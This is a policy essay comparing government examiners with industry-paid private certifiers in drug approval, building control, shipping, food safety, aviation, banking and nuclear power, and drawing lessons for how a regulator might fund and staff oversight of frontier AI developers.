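A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can't choose a rival to the FDA, so any dependence the fees create is the agency's dependence on the industry as a whole. That dependence is strongest when the fees come up for renewal. Congress introduced them in 1992 and has to renew them every five years. The current law runs until September 2027.

BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that as the date approached in past renewals, the FDA had to prepare layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers. BIO argues that delay would harm patients, but the threat of layoffs also gives the industry bargaining power, because an agency that may lose thousands of reviewers in a few months will find it hard to reject terms the companies want.

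The FDA has also come to rely more on fees. The first five-year programme was expected to raise $327 million in total, and drug companies now pay nearly five times that every year. Across the agency, money from Congress grew by about 2% between fiscal 2021 and 2026, while fee revenue grew by more than 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

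In return for the fees, the FDA accepts performance goals, which it discusses with the industry before each renewal. These include target times for decisions, usually about ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. Supporters think this is a good arrangement, and the FDA credits the programme with "tremendous public health benefits" because more reviewers can get safe and effective drugs to patients. An extra year spent reviewing a good drug harms the people who needed it, even if nobody counts them.

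Critics worry that reviewers facing a deadline will approve drugs despite unanswered safety questions. The best-known evidence comes from Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, who reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected it but stood by their conclusion. Another possible explanation is that drugs that are harder to evaluate both take longer to review and have more safety problems later.

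Even if the critics are right, their evidence is mainly about deadlines. Congress could set deadlines for a taxpayer-funded agency, or charge fees without setting deadlines. Fees and deadlines tend to come together because companies that pay for a service want it quickly. A drug company also pays its fee when it applies and doesn't get it back if the FDA rejects the drug, so the agency has no immediate financial reason to approve it.

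Nuclear regulation is moving in the same direction. Since August 2026, fixed caps have limited what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can charge for some safety reviews, under an executive order that also calls for fixed deadlines. The Commission can't bill an applicant beyond the cap, even if the review is harder than expected.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could create a similar problem for AI. Developers paying for the reviews would reasonably ask for a time limit. The limit would do the least damage if the agency had to explain any delay past it, and the most if the model could then go on sale automatically. A standing team of examiners faces less pressure to hurry because most of its work doesn't hold up a release.

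### What standing teams would cost five developers

AI laws in New York and Illinois already use levies, but mostly to pay for handling reports, which is a smaller job than supervising developers. ARI says developers should fund private verifiers. It also wants "dedicated funding" for government examiners but doesn't say that developers should provide it.

A levy for full supervision would have to raise much more. Suppose each of five developers gets a team of 20 examiners, the size of the larger Federal Reserve teams in 2014. At the nuclear regulator's rate of $337 an hour for 1,481 hours a year, each examiner would cost about $500,000, including support and offices, and all 100 would cost about $50 million. Another $10 million for outside specialists and computing would bring the total to $60 million a year.

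The table divides that bill among five invented developers with combined revenue of $100 billion.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal split | Split by revenue | Share of the agency's income if split by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $12 million | $30 million | 50% |
| B | $30 billion | $12 million | $18 million | 30% |
| C | $15 billion | $12 million | $9 million | 15% |
| D | $4 billion | $12 million | $2.4 million | 4% |
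| E | $1 billion | $12 million | $0.6 million | 1% |

An equal split is hard on small developers. E would pay 1.2% of its revenue, 50 times A's percentage. If the bill were split by revenue, each developer would pay 0.06% of its revenue, but A would provide half of the agency's income, over three times the share Washington Mutual provided at the OTS. Even with an equal split, each developer would provide 20%, so a regulator with only five companies to charge can't avoid relying heavily on some of them.

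How much this matters depends on what happens when a developer leaves. Suppose A stops training frontier models. If the agency charges a fixed 0.06% of revenue, as the OCC charges a fixed rate on assets, it loses $30 million but saves only about $12 million by disbanding A's team. A's executives would know about that $18 million shortfall when they argued with an examiner. If the law sets the total first, as it does for nuclear power, the remaining four developers make up the difference. They would complain, but the agency would have little financial reason to keep A happy. A single national regulator would also prevent developers from switching regulators, as Countrywide did.

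Private audits would look much cheaper. Based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, five second-level audits would cost $5 million a year or slightly more. They estimate that a continuous audit would cost several million dollars. If that means $5 million, which is a guess, five would cost $25 million. The government would still have to check the auditors, and twenty officials at the same $500,000 each would add $10 million. The total would be about $15 million with yearly audits or $35 million with continuous ones.

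Most of the difference in cost comes from the amount of work. At $500,000 per person, a $1 million audit pays for two people for a year, while the government team has 20. Keeping 20 private auditors permanently inside each company would probably cost as much as the government team, and perhaps more, since their firms would want a profit.

The weakest assumption is the cost of the examiners. The nuclear regulator spends about $228,000 on salary and benefits for each employee doing this kind of work, and AI specialists can earn far more. If the agency had to pay twice as much, the total bill would rise from $60 million to about $83 million, which would still be less than 0.1% of the five developers' revenue.

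## What happened when private certifiers replaced government inspectors

Governments have let private certifiers do much of the work of public inspectors on buildings, ships and aircraft, and American food companies hire private auditors to check plants that officials seldom visit. Each arrangement is best known for a disaster, which critics often cite as proof that private checking doesn't work.

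Disasters are a biased sample of inspectors' work because inquiries don't cover the towers that never burned. Suppose private inspectors approve 900 towers, public inspectors approve 100, and 1% of the towers in each group are dangerous. Private inspectors would then have approved nine of the ten dangerous towers, even though they were as careful as the public ones. An inquiry can explain how an inspector missed a problem and whether the wish to keep a client contributed. Comparing how often each kind of inspector misses problems requires counting the safe towers they approved as well as the dangerous ones.

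### England's approved inspectors

Council inspectors checked all building work in England until the Building Act 1984 let developers hire a private "approved inspector" instead. Michael Heseltine, the minister who proposed the change, wanted the industry "to achieve greater self-regulation". The Labour MP Ann Taylor warned that inspectors who relied on a few developers for work "could become less than independent".

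At first the only approved inspector was the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. Many competitors entered the market from the late 1990s. Developers could hire a private inspector or use their local council, which also charged fees, so public inspectors had to compete for customers. One private firm promised in a 1997 booklet that "plans are never rejected", according to the journalist Peter Apps, who investigated the system for the magazine Inside Housing.

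In June 2017, fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The inspectors who had approved the cladding worked for the local council, which also owned the tower. Grenfell was therefore a failure of public inspection, although the public inquiry partly blamed the private market. It found that private "approved inspectors" had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competition had given council inspectors a similar conflict of interest. Many builders had come to treat both kinds of inspector mainly as a source of advice.

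The inspectors also worked from a bad standard. The law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and official guidance explained how to achieve this. Most of the industry thought the guidance only required cladding panels to meet a grade called Class 0, which was based on how fast flames spread over a surface. A panel with aluminium on the outside and flammable plastic inside could therefore pass. Officials heard in 2014 that builders were putting such panels on towers because of the Class 0 standard, but did not act.

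An inspector could check a tower against the guidance and, in good faith, approve a building that was dangerous in a fire. The broader legal requirement gave inspectors grounds to ask whether the wall was safe, but few seem to have used it. If legislators require AI developers to keep risk "acceptable" and detailed guidance follows, reviewers may likewise check the guidance and stop asking about the risk.

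Inspectors also helped lower the standard. In 2015, a body representing both public and private inspectors accepted that an expert's written opinion could replace a fire test. A year later, NHBC said it would accept some combinations of materials, including the type of panel used on Grenfell, without a test or an expert's opinion. It explained this at a conference where the government's main fire safety official also spoke.

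### Who approved the dangerous towers

Apps asked councils to say who had signed off the towers in their areas that had dangerous aluminium cladding. Of the 78 councils with such towers, 33 answered, covering 172 of the 457 towers then known.

| Towers with dangerous cladding | Council inspectors | NHBC | Other private inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that councils reported | 64 (37%) | 52 (30%) | 56 (33%) | 172 |
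| Tower Hamlets only | 18 (26%) | 39 (56%) | 13 (19%) | 70 |
| Everywhere else | 46 (45%) | 13 (13%) | 43 (42%) | 102 |

Private inspectors approved 63% of the dangerous towers, but experts told Apps that this was roughly their share of such work. If so, private and government inspectors approved dangerous towers at about the same rate. The comparison is rough because Apps had no exact figure for how many towers each group had approved. Tower Hamlets, a London borough, supplied 41% of the sample, and private inspectors approved 55% of the dangerous towers elsewhere. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that private inspectors caused the cladding crisis.

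The case of New Capital Quay, a London development of 12 blocks with the same type of cladding as Grenfell, suggests a limit to Weil's proposal that insurers should replace paid certifiers. NHBC both approved and insured the development, so it had a financial reason to look for expensive defects. It approved the blocks anyway, and later agreed to pay for the cladding's removal. An insurer can only avoid a loss it foresees, and NHBC probably misjudged the cladding in much the same way as everyone else.

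### England takes away the choice

After the Grenfell fire, the Building Safety Act 2022 created a national regulator that approves work on high-rise homes and other higher-risk buildings. Developers can no longer choose the inspector for these buildings, though they still can for most other work. The Grenfell inquiry asked the government to have experts reconsider whether developers should keep that choice.

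The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator. It wants new public bodies to assign inspectors to each project based on competence, capacity and risk. Private firms would still do inspections, but developers would no longer choose them, an arrangement similar to the random assignment in the Gujarat experiment. During a transition, developers could state a preference for an inspector.

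The panel also found that private inspectors can't issue a formal order to stop work or fix a fault, a weakness that an AI audit mandate could easily repeat. They have to hand the project back to the council instead, and some may delay because doing so loses them the client. The panel would let them issue both kinds of order but would leave prosecution to public authorities. An AI auditor with a similar power could have ordered the developer in the invented case to stop using its model until the safety team had run the test.

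Competition had also made inspections less frequent. In 2012 and 2013, the government removed several points at which builders had to notify the council, and clients could then shop for an inspector who visited less often. The panel heard of ordinary houses that nobody inspected until they were finished, when structural defects were hidden. It suggested compulsory inspections at key stages, with fees that cover their cost.

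The panel is almost as critical of the councils. Some no longer meet their legal duty to oversee building work, and many are reluctant to pay for enforcement even when they have evidence of a breach. Councils often spend inspection fees on other services. When a private inspection company fails, as the Assent Group did, councils have to take over its unfinished projects without warning. An AI regulator that relied on two or three auditors would need a plan for one of them failing.

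In its response to the *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), the UK government accepts the panel's diagnosis but promises only to analyse the proposed remedies further and, where necessary, consult on them.

### New South Wales audits its certifiers

The Australian state of New South Wales opened building certification to private firms in 1998. Whoever holds the planning approval, often the developer, hires the certifier, and councils compete with private firms for the work. ABCB's *Integrity of private building surveyors and their role in enforcement* recounts that a national review in 2018 recommended legal controls on private certifiers' conflicts of interest, stronger powers to supervise building work, and a duty to report problems.

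That December, cracks forced residents out of Sydney's new Opal Tower, and in June 2019 residents of Mascot Towers also had to leave. A parliamentary inquiry followed. Its report, *Regulation of building standards, building quality and building disputes*, urged the government to carry out recommendations from Michael Lambert's earlier review, including regular audits of certifiers and expert panels to assess complex projects.

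New South Wales kept private certification and increased public oversight of it. According to the NSW Government's *How we audit building certifiers*, officials can audit any certifier at any time, demand records and answers, and take documents as evidence. They focus on certifiers with past complaints, technically difficult projects, or buildings that turned out to have serious defects. They publish disciplinary action in a register that customers can check.

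Officials audit council certifiers as well as private ones, and have found problems in both groups. Sherrard (2025), the state's Building Commissioner, described an audit of 38 apartment projects in which private and council certifiers had both missed required inspections, applied the wrong version of the building code and overlooked fire safety deficiencies. A larger audit covered 728 houses and every certifier licensed only for houses and other small buildings, 235 private and 192 employed by councils. Some had relied on photographs for inspections. Sherrard presented only the combined findings, without the separate failure rates that would have allowed an unusually good comparison of the two groups.

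It is hard to tell whether the extra oversight has improved buildings. Building Commission NSW's *2025 Strata Defects Survey* (2026) found serious defects in 53% of apartment buildings, the same as in 2023. The first survey, in 2021, found them in 39%. However, the regulator cautioned that it had asked the question differently in 2021, according to Insurance News' *Watchdog sees ‘promising findings’ in NSW strata survey*.

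Newer buildings appear to have fewer defects. Waterproofing defects affected 22% of buildings registered between 2022 and 2024, compared with 52% of those registered between 2018 and 2021, and fire safety defects fell from 32% to 16%. The reforms may explain some of the improvement. But the older buildings have had more time to develop leaks, the improvement could have come from better builders rather than better certifiers, and Building Commission NSW's survey had a response rate of only 42%.

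Public control can also create conflicts of interest. Lane Cove Council in Sydney helped develop a building of apartments and public parking, kept ownership of most of it, and remained its regulator. The state Ombudsman found that the council's governance was wholly inadequate to manage this conflict, according to In the Cove's *NSW Ombudsman Finds Lane Cove Council’s Conduct at Pottery Lane “Unreasonable”* (2026). Grenfell Tower's council was also both owner and regulator. A government that invested in an AI developer, or depended on its models for defence, would have similar reasons to hope its examiners found no problems.

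In August 2026, the state parliament passed another reform, which has not yet come into force. It raises the maximum penalty for certifiers who break the conflict-of-interest rules from A$33,000 to A$1.1 million. Hales, Sundercombe and Boswell (2026), in *NSW Parliament passed Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Bill 2026*, explain that a conviction will also bring an automatic 120-day suspension, and that objective factors will replace the current, more subjective test for conflicts. Only a building's owner will be able to apply for approval, which rules out builders that don't own the site. But a developer that owns the site can apparently still pick its own certifier, so the biggest conflict of interest remains.

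### The Erika and its certificates

Shipping has relied on private certifiers for much longer. Classification societies, which began by rating ships for insurers, write technical rules for hulls and machinery and survey ships to check that they comply. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, is legally responsible for enforcing international safety rules, but many flag states authorise the societies to do the surveys and issue the certificates. The shipowner chooses a society from those the flag state accepts, pays it, and can switch to another.

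The Erika was a 24-year-old tanker that flew the Maltese flag. In 1998 its owner switched classification societies, from the French Bureau Veritas to the Italian RINA. A RINA surveyor noted corrosion in November 1999 but let the ship keep sailing, with closer checks due in January. On 12 December the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence, because it had renewed the Erika's certificate without a proper inspection. They also convicted the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship after its own vetting. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Total missed the danger even though it had its own reputation at stake and, unlike RINA, was not paid by the shipowner. Government inspectors who had boarded the ship in various ports in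 earlier years missed it too.

The European Union responded by supervising the societies more closely. A 2001 directive required that when a ship changed societies, the old one tell the new one about any overdue surveys and unfinished repairs, so that the owner couldn't avoid them by switching. Under rules from 2009, the European Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its relevant turnover and withdraw the recognition it needs to act for EU flag states. An EU agency inspects the societies' offices and some of the ships they have surveyed, but shipowners still choose and pay the societies.

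The rule on handing over unfinished business would be easy to copy. If a frontier developer replaced its auditor, a law could require the old auditor to give the new one every unresolved finding. Illinois currently has no such rule, so a developer could replace an auditor who insisted on seeing the missing test log, and the new auditor might not learn that the log was missing.

### Comparing certifiers in port

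Unlike most of the other industries in this section, shipping has a second inspection by someone the owner didn't choose. A country can send its own inspectors aboard foreign ships in its ports and detain those that are unsafe. European countries and Canada coordinate this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. When inspectors detain a ship, they also decide whether the classification society should have caught the fault.

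The Paris organisation publishes each society's results over three years and grades its performance from high to very low. The best-known societies have such detentions in well under 1% of inspections. Some small societies do far worse, so private certifiers can differ greatly in quality even under the same international rules.

In a hypothetical example, inspectors examine 10,000 ships certified by society A and detain 10 for faults the society should have found, a rate of 0.1%. They examine 200 ships certified by society B and detain four for the same reason, a rate of 2%. B's rate is 20 times A's, but it is based on only four detentions, and B may certify older ships, which are harder to maintain. A fair comparison would match ships of similar age and type. Even so, an insurer or a flag state learns more from these figures than from a single shipwreck.

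Since 2011, the Paris countries have also used the society's record, along with the ship's age, type, flag and operating company, to decide how often to inspect it. High-risk ships can expect an inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships only every two or three years. An owner who picks a lenient society may therefore lose more time to inspections, which gives owners a reason to prefer a strict certifier.

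An AI regulator could similarly examine developers more often when their auditor has a poor record. Officials would probably be more willing to do this than to revoke a lenient auditor's licence, the penalty Ball proposes.

### High scores before food poisoning

Food retailers and manufacturers in the United States began to demand private audits from their suppliers, partly because government inspections were infrequent. No law replaced government inspectors with these auditors. Suppliers usually paid for the audits and chose the auditor, sometimes from a list their customer had approved.

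In March 2008, an auditor from AIB International gave the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, a "superior" rating. The company had paid for the audit and knew the date in advance. Within a year, investigators had linked the company's products to a salmonella outbreak that sickened more than 700 people and may have contributed to nine deaths. They also found that the company had shipped peanut products after its own tests detected salmonella. Its chief executive later received a 28-year prison sentence.

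Government officials had done no better. Georgia state inspectors had visited the Blakely plant repeatedly and recorded mostly minor problems. Another of the company's plants, in Texas, had operated for years without a state licence or inspection.

Nestlé's own audits of Peanut Corporation of America did work. After auditing the Blakely plant in 2002, Nestlé decided not to buy from it. In 2006 it also rejected the Texas plant, where its auditors found evidence of rodents. Kellogg, which relied on the AIB audits, bought Peanut Corporation's paste and had to recall its own products at a cost of about $70 million. The visits were years apart, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But AIB's client was the seller, while Nestlé's auditors worked for a buyer that would suffer if the peanuts were contaminated.

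On 25 July 2011, an auditor working for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs gave the packing operation at Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a score of 96% and a rating of "superior". Contaminated melons from the farm soon caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. The farm had recently stopped washing its melons with a disinfectant. The auditor had noted this, but federal guidance only recommended disinfectant, and the audit's standard was ordinary industry practice.

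According to a 2012 congressional investigation, the farm's owners said they had replaced their old washing equipment because the auditor the year before the outbreak had called it a possible source of contamination. They bought second-hand equipment designed for potatoes, which was difficult to clean. The next auditor saw the new equipment and gave the farm a higher score. The Food and Drug Administration had never inspected the farm before the outbreak.

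The Jensen audit resembles a compliance review under a weak safety framework. In the peanut case, by contrast, the plant was hiding test results that would have mattered under any standard. A law that gives auditors access to all test results and penalizes withholding them would help prevent concealment, but it would not fix weak standards.

Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act after the peanut outbreak and a few months before the melon outbreak. The act requires food companies to plan how they will prevent contamination, and sets minimum frequencies for government inspections. It also created a programme in which accredited private auditors certify foreign food suppliers. The suppliers pay these auditors, but the auditors must notify the government immediately if they discover a serious risk to public health.

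Some evidence suggests that private audits improve ordinary practice. Crandall, Van Loo and colleagues (2012) surveyed 174 Walmart suppliers after the retailer made them obtain certification under stricter private standards. Most agreed that meeting the standards required safer products and often meant better procedures and more staff training. But the survey recorded only the suppliers' opinions, and it had no comparison group or count of illnesses. The results make it plausible that a customer can raise standards by demanding audits, but they are little evidence of how often audits catch a supplier that skimps on safety.

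### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Aircraft certification uses a third arrangement, in which the manufacturer's own employees act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on company engineers to check that designs meet its rules, because it could never hire enough people to do all the checking itself. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with FAA staff directly. A 2005 rule let it authorise a whole organisation instead. Boeing received this authority in 2009, and from then on its managers chose the employees, paid by Boeing, who would approve work on the FAA's behalf.

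The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A team of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. It found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to judge it properly, partly because Boeing's documents didn't clearly explain how the system had developed. The FAA had delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, while Boeing was making MCAS more powerful.

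The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, showed the effects of employees' divided loyalties. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

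The FAA's own decisions were also poor. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened within five months of the first.

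Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. It is illegal for managers to put undue pressure on these employees. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, because managers could still influence an employee's pay.

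Delegation in aviation also has a good record. No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, when manufacturers certified much of their own work. Delegation may have contributed by freeing FAA staff to concentrate on the hardest questions, or the industry may have been safe for other reasons. Anyone who concludes from the 737 MAX crashes that delegation can't work has to account for this record.

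If a law let AI developers' safety teams certify models for the government, they would be in much the same position as Boeing's engineers. They know the systems better than any outsider, but their managers decide their pay. The two employees in the invented case might have found the missing test faster than an auditor could, but they would have needed a safe way to report it to someone outside the company.

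### Evidence from ordinary inspections

Disasters are poor evidence about averages, so studies of ordinary inspections are also useful. California's workplace safety agency chose some companies for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. This is strong evidence that public inspection can work, but the study compared it with no inspection, so it can't show whether private inspectors would have achieved less.

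Hardly any of the evidence from these industries compares public and private inspectors doing the same job. Apps's count of towers comes closest, and it shows little difference. How inspectors worked seems to matter more than whether they were public or private. Nestlé's auditors answered to the buyer, and European ports recheck the work of classification societies and publish the results. The Building Control Independent Panel considers gas and electrical work the clearest success among England's self-certification schemes. In those trades, regulators license each installer and periodically reassess them. This is the panel's judgement, not a measured comparison, but it fits the same pattern, in which someone the certifier can't ignore rechecks the work.

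Port inspectors can rank certifiers because they board thousands of ships a year. Five frontier developers are too few for an agency to rank auditors by company, but it could count individual facts instead. Each audit might confirm 200 facts, such as the date of a test or the name of the person who approved a release, and officials might recheck 50 of them. An auditor that got 2% wrong would average one error in those 50, and one that got 20% wrong would average ten. The agency could tell these two auditors apart within a year, without waiting for a catastrophe, but only on questions that have a right answer.

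## How government examiners have performed in banking and nuclear power

Economists have measured the effects of bank examination more carefully than those of most other government supervision. The main difficulty is that examiners spend the most time at large and troubled banks. Simply comparing closely examined banks with the rest would make examination look harmful, because many of the closely examined banks were already in trouble.

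### Banks that get more attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this problem by using the borders of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which haven't changed since 1913. Each regional Reserve Bank supervises the banking companies based in its district. At the end of 2014, the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank can therefore be among the largest in its own district even if it would not be in another.

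Time records show that examiners spent more than twice as many hours on the five or so largest banks in a district as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. Researchers matched each of these banks with two similar ones in other districts that weren't among the largest there, and compared the two groups from 1991 to 2014.

The closely supervised banks had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, although the statistical evidence for that average is fairly weak. Their earnings also fluctuated about 40% less. The differences were largest during downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. Profits and growth were about the same in both groups, so closer supervision doesn't seem to have reduced either.

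Being the biggest bank in a region might reduce risk for other reasons, such as more loyal customers. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for this and got similar results, but they can't rule it out. Their method also leaves out the very largest banks, because no bank of that size ranks low in its district. Failures were too rare to study, so the results are about risk rather than failure.

The study can't show which of the examiners' activities helped. Their questions may give a bank's own risk managers more influence. An AI company's safety team might benefit in the same way if executives knew that an examiner would ask why they had ignored the team's advice.

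### When the examiners left

In the early 1980s, the agency that supervised savings institutions in Texas and nearby states moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* recounts that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department quit rather than move, leaving two field examiners for almost 500 institutions. In 1986, national officials sent in 250 staff from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations.

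Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. Institutions in the affected region made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which made them more likely to fail. Their failures were also more expensive, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions. An earlier version of the paper reports that the additional risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived.

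In their 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche found none of the same patterns at otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor, which suggests that the region's dependence on oil doesn't explain these failures. This is strong evidence that examiners matter, because the rules stayed the same and only the number of examiners changed. However, it measures the harm from removing almost all the examiners, so it doesn't show whether 20 examiners at an AI developer would achieve more than ten, or more than a team of private auditors.

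### Two examiners, one bank

Examiners can also disagree about the same bank. Under American law, federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the two groups' grades. Because the schedule is fixed, a consistent difference in grades must come mostly from the examiners rather than the banks.

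The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered banks' grades almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising grades more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge.

A tougher grade isn't always more accurate, but Agarwal and colleagues found that when state examiners were more lenient with a bank, it was more likely to get into severe trouble later. They attribute the leniency to state regulators caring more about the local economy and having fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners are lenient because they hope to get jobs at banks, although their 2012 draft had suggested that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states.

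An examiner can therefore be too lenient without being corrupt or taking a fee from a client.

An AI regulator could use two teams in rotation so that no developer always faced the more lenient one, but it would struggle to tell which team was more lenient. Suppose each of five developers is examined once a year, and the teams swap every year. After two years, each team has done five examinations. If one team lowers grades 20% of the time and the other 10%, the expected number of downgrades is 1 for the first team and 0.5 for the second, which is far too small a difference to notice. The teams would learn more by independently grading the same evidence and then explaining their disagreements.

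### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money. At the end of that year, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave quickly if they became worried. The bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

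The table follows the events in the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, published seven weeks after the failure.

| Date | What examiners did | What was happening at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Pointed out weaknesses in managing interest-rate risk, but only as advice | It grew past $100 billion in assets, then $200 billion |
| November 2021 | Issued six formal findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals | It still had the top grade for liquidity |
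| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | It had recently changed its assumptions about deposits, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller |
| August 2022 | Lowered its overall grade from 2 to 3, the first downgrade since 2017, and planned an informal enforcement agreement | It had begun failing its own liquidity stress tests |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on interest-rate risk and planned another downgrade | It had warned that income from interest would fall |
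| 10 March 2023 | Had not finished the agreement or the downgrade | It failed, a day after customers withdrew over $40 billion |

Examiners underestimated how quickly the deposits could leave, partly because a standard measure counted large business accounts as stable funding. A model that the Federal Reserve used to plan examinations recommended 50 hours on liquidity in 2020, compared with 2,880 on loans. Officials told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model was designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

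A shortage of examiners was also part of the problem at first. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, even though it was growing. The bank still failed after their hours rose to 24,719 in 2022, which is the work of about 17 people at the nuclear regulator's 1,481 hours per person per year. That is close to the 20 examiners per developer in the earlier cost estimate.

### Why they did not force a correction

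The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors kept gathering evidence when they already had enough to act. In late 2021, the new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient. Officials decided they couldn't yet justify this because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.

Decisions also needed agreement from too many people. The San Francisco Reserve Bank had the authority to change a grade itself but in practice sought approval from staff in Washington. The informal agreement needed input from supervisors and lawyers at several agencies, who also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. The agreement was still a draft after more than seven months.

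Political pressure seems to have made examiners more cautious. Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that their leaders wanted them to reduce the burden on banks and prove more before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021, examiners who had told the bank to expect an agreement about its computer systems dropped the plan because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

The Federal Reserve Board staff who checked the examiners' work didn't notice the problem either. For 2022, they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong", the highest rating. The review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors.

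Jeremy Newell, a bank lawyer and fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, disputes that examiners were timid. In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), he argues that they were assertive about the wrong things, spending their effort on committees and procedures when they should have focused on whether the bank could survive.

The list of open findings partly supports Newell. The bank had 31 when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. About half concerned computer systems, data or suppliers, while six concerned liquidity and only one interest-rate risk. A board with 31 findings to address may well start with the easiest.

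But better-chosen findings wouldn't have been enough. Examiners had identified serious liquidity problems 16 months before the failure, and Newell also criticises them for not enforcing liquidity rules they knew the bank was breaking. Looking only at financial results would have been risky too, because the first team of examiners had done much of that and had judged the bank's managers satisfactory partly because profits were good.

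A newer review also found that supervisors acted too slowly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from the consulting firm Starling and announced its initial findings in September 2026. She said supervisors had known about Silicon Valley Bank's major weaknesses at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026).

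Neither review is fully independent. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first one about their own institution. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questions Starling's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 loosening of bank rules that the first review partly blamed. The letter also notes that Bowman voted for the loosening. According to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, the preliminary report mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews, so it adds little new evidence. Still, people with opposing reasons to shift the blame agree that examiners knew enough to do more.

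### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in its steel lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant's emergency systems would have had to keep the core from melting.

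The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the plant throughout the years the hole was growing, and they had clues. A photograph from a shutdown in April 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits flowing down from the lid. Filters in a radiation monitor normally lasted for weeks but were clogging with rust and boric acid every few days.

Later inquiries found that inspectors knew about some of these signs but didn't realise what they meant. The Commission considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant and hadn't prepared its inspectors to look for this kind of corrosion. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Commission should have identified or prevented the damage.

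The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, made this harder by telling the Commission that its inspections of the lid had been more thorough than they were. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million after admitting that employees had misled the government. Resident inspectors could have looked at more of the evidence themselves, but they couldn't check every part of the plant.

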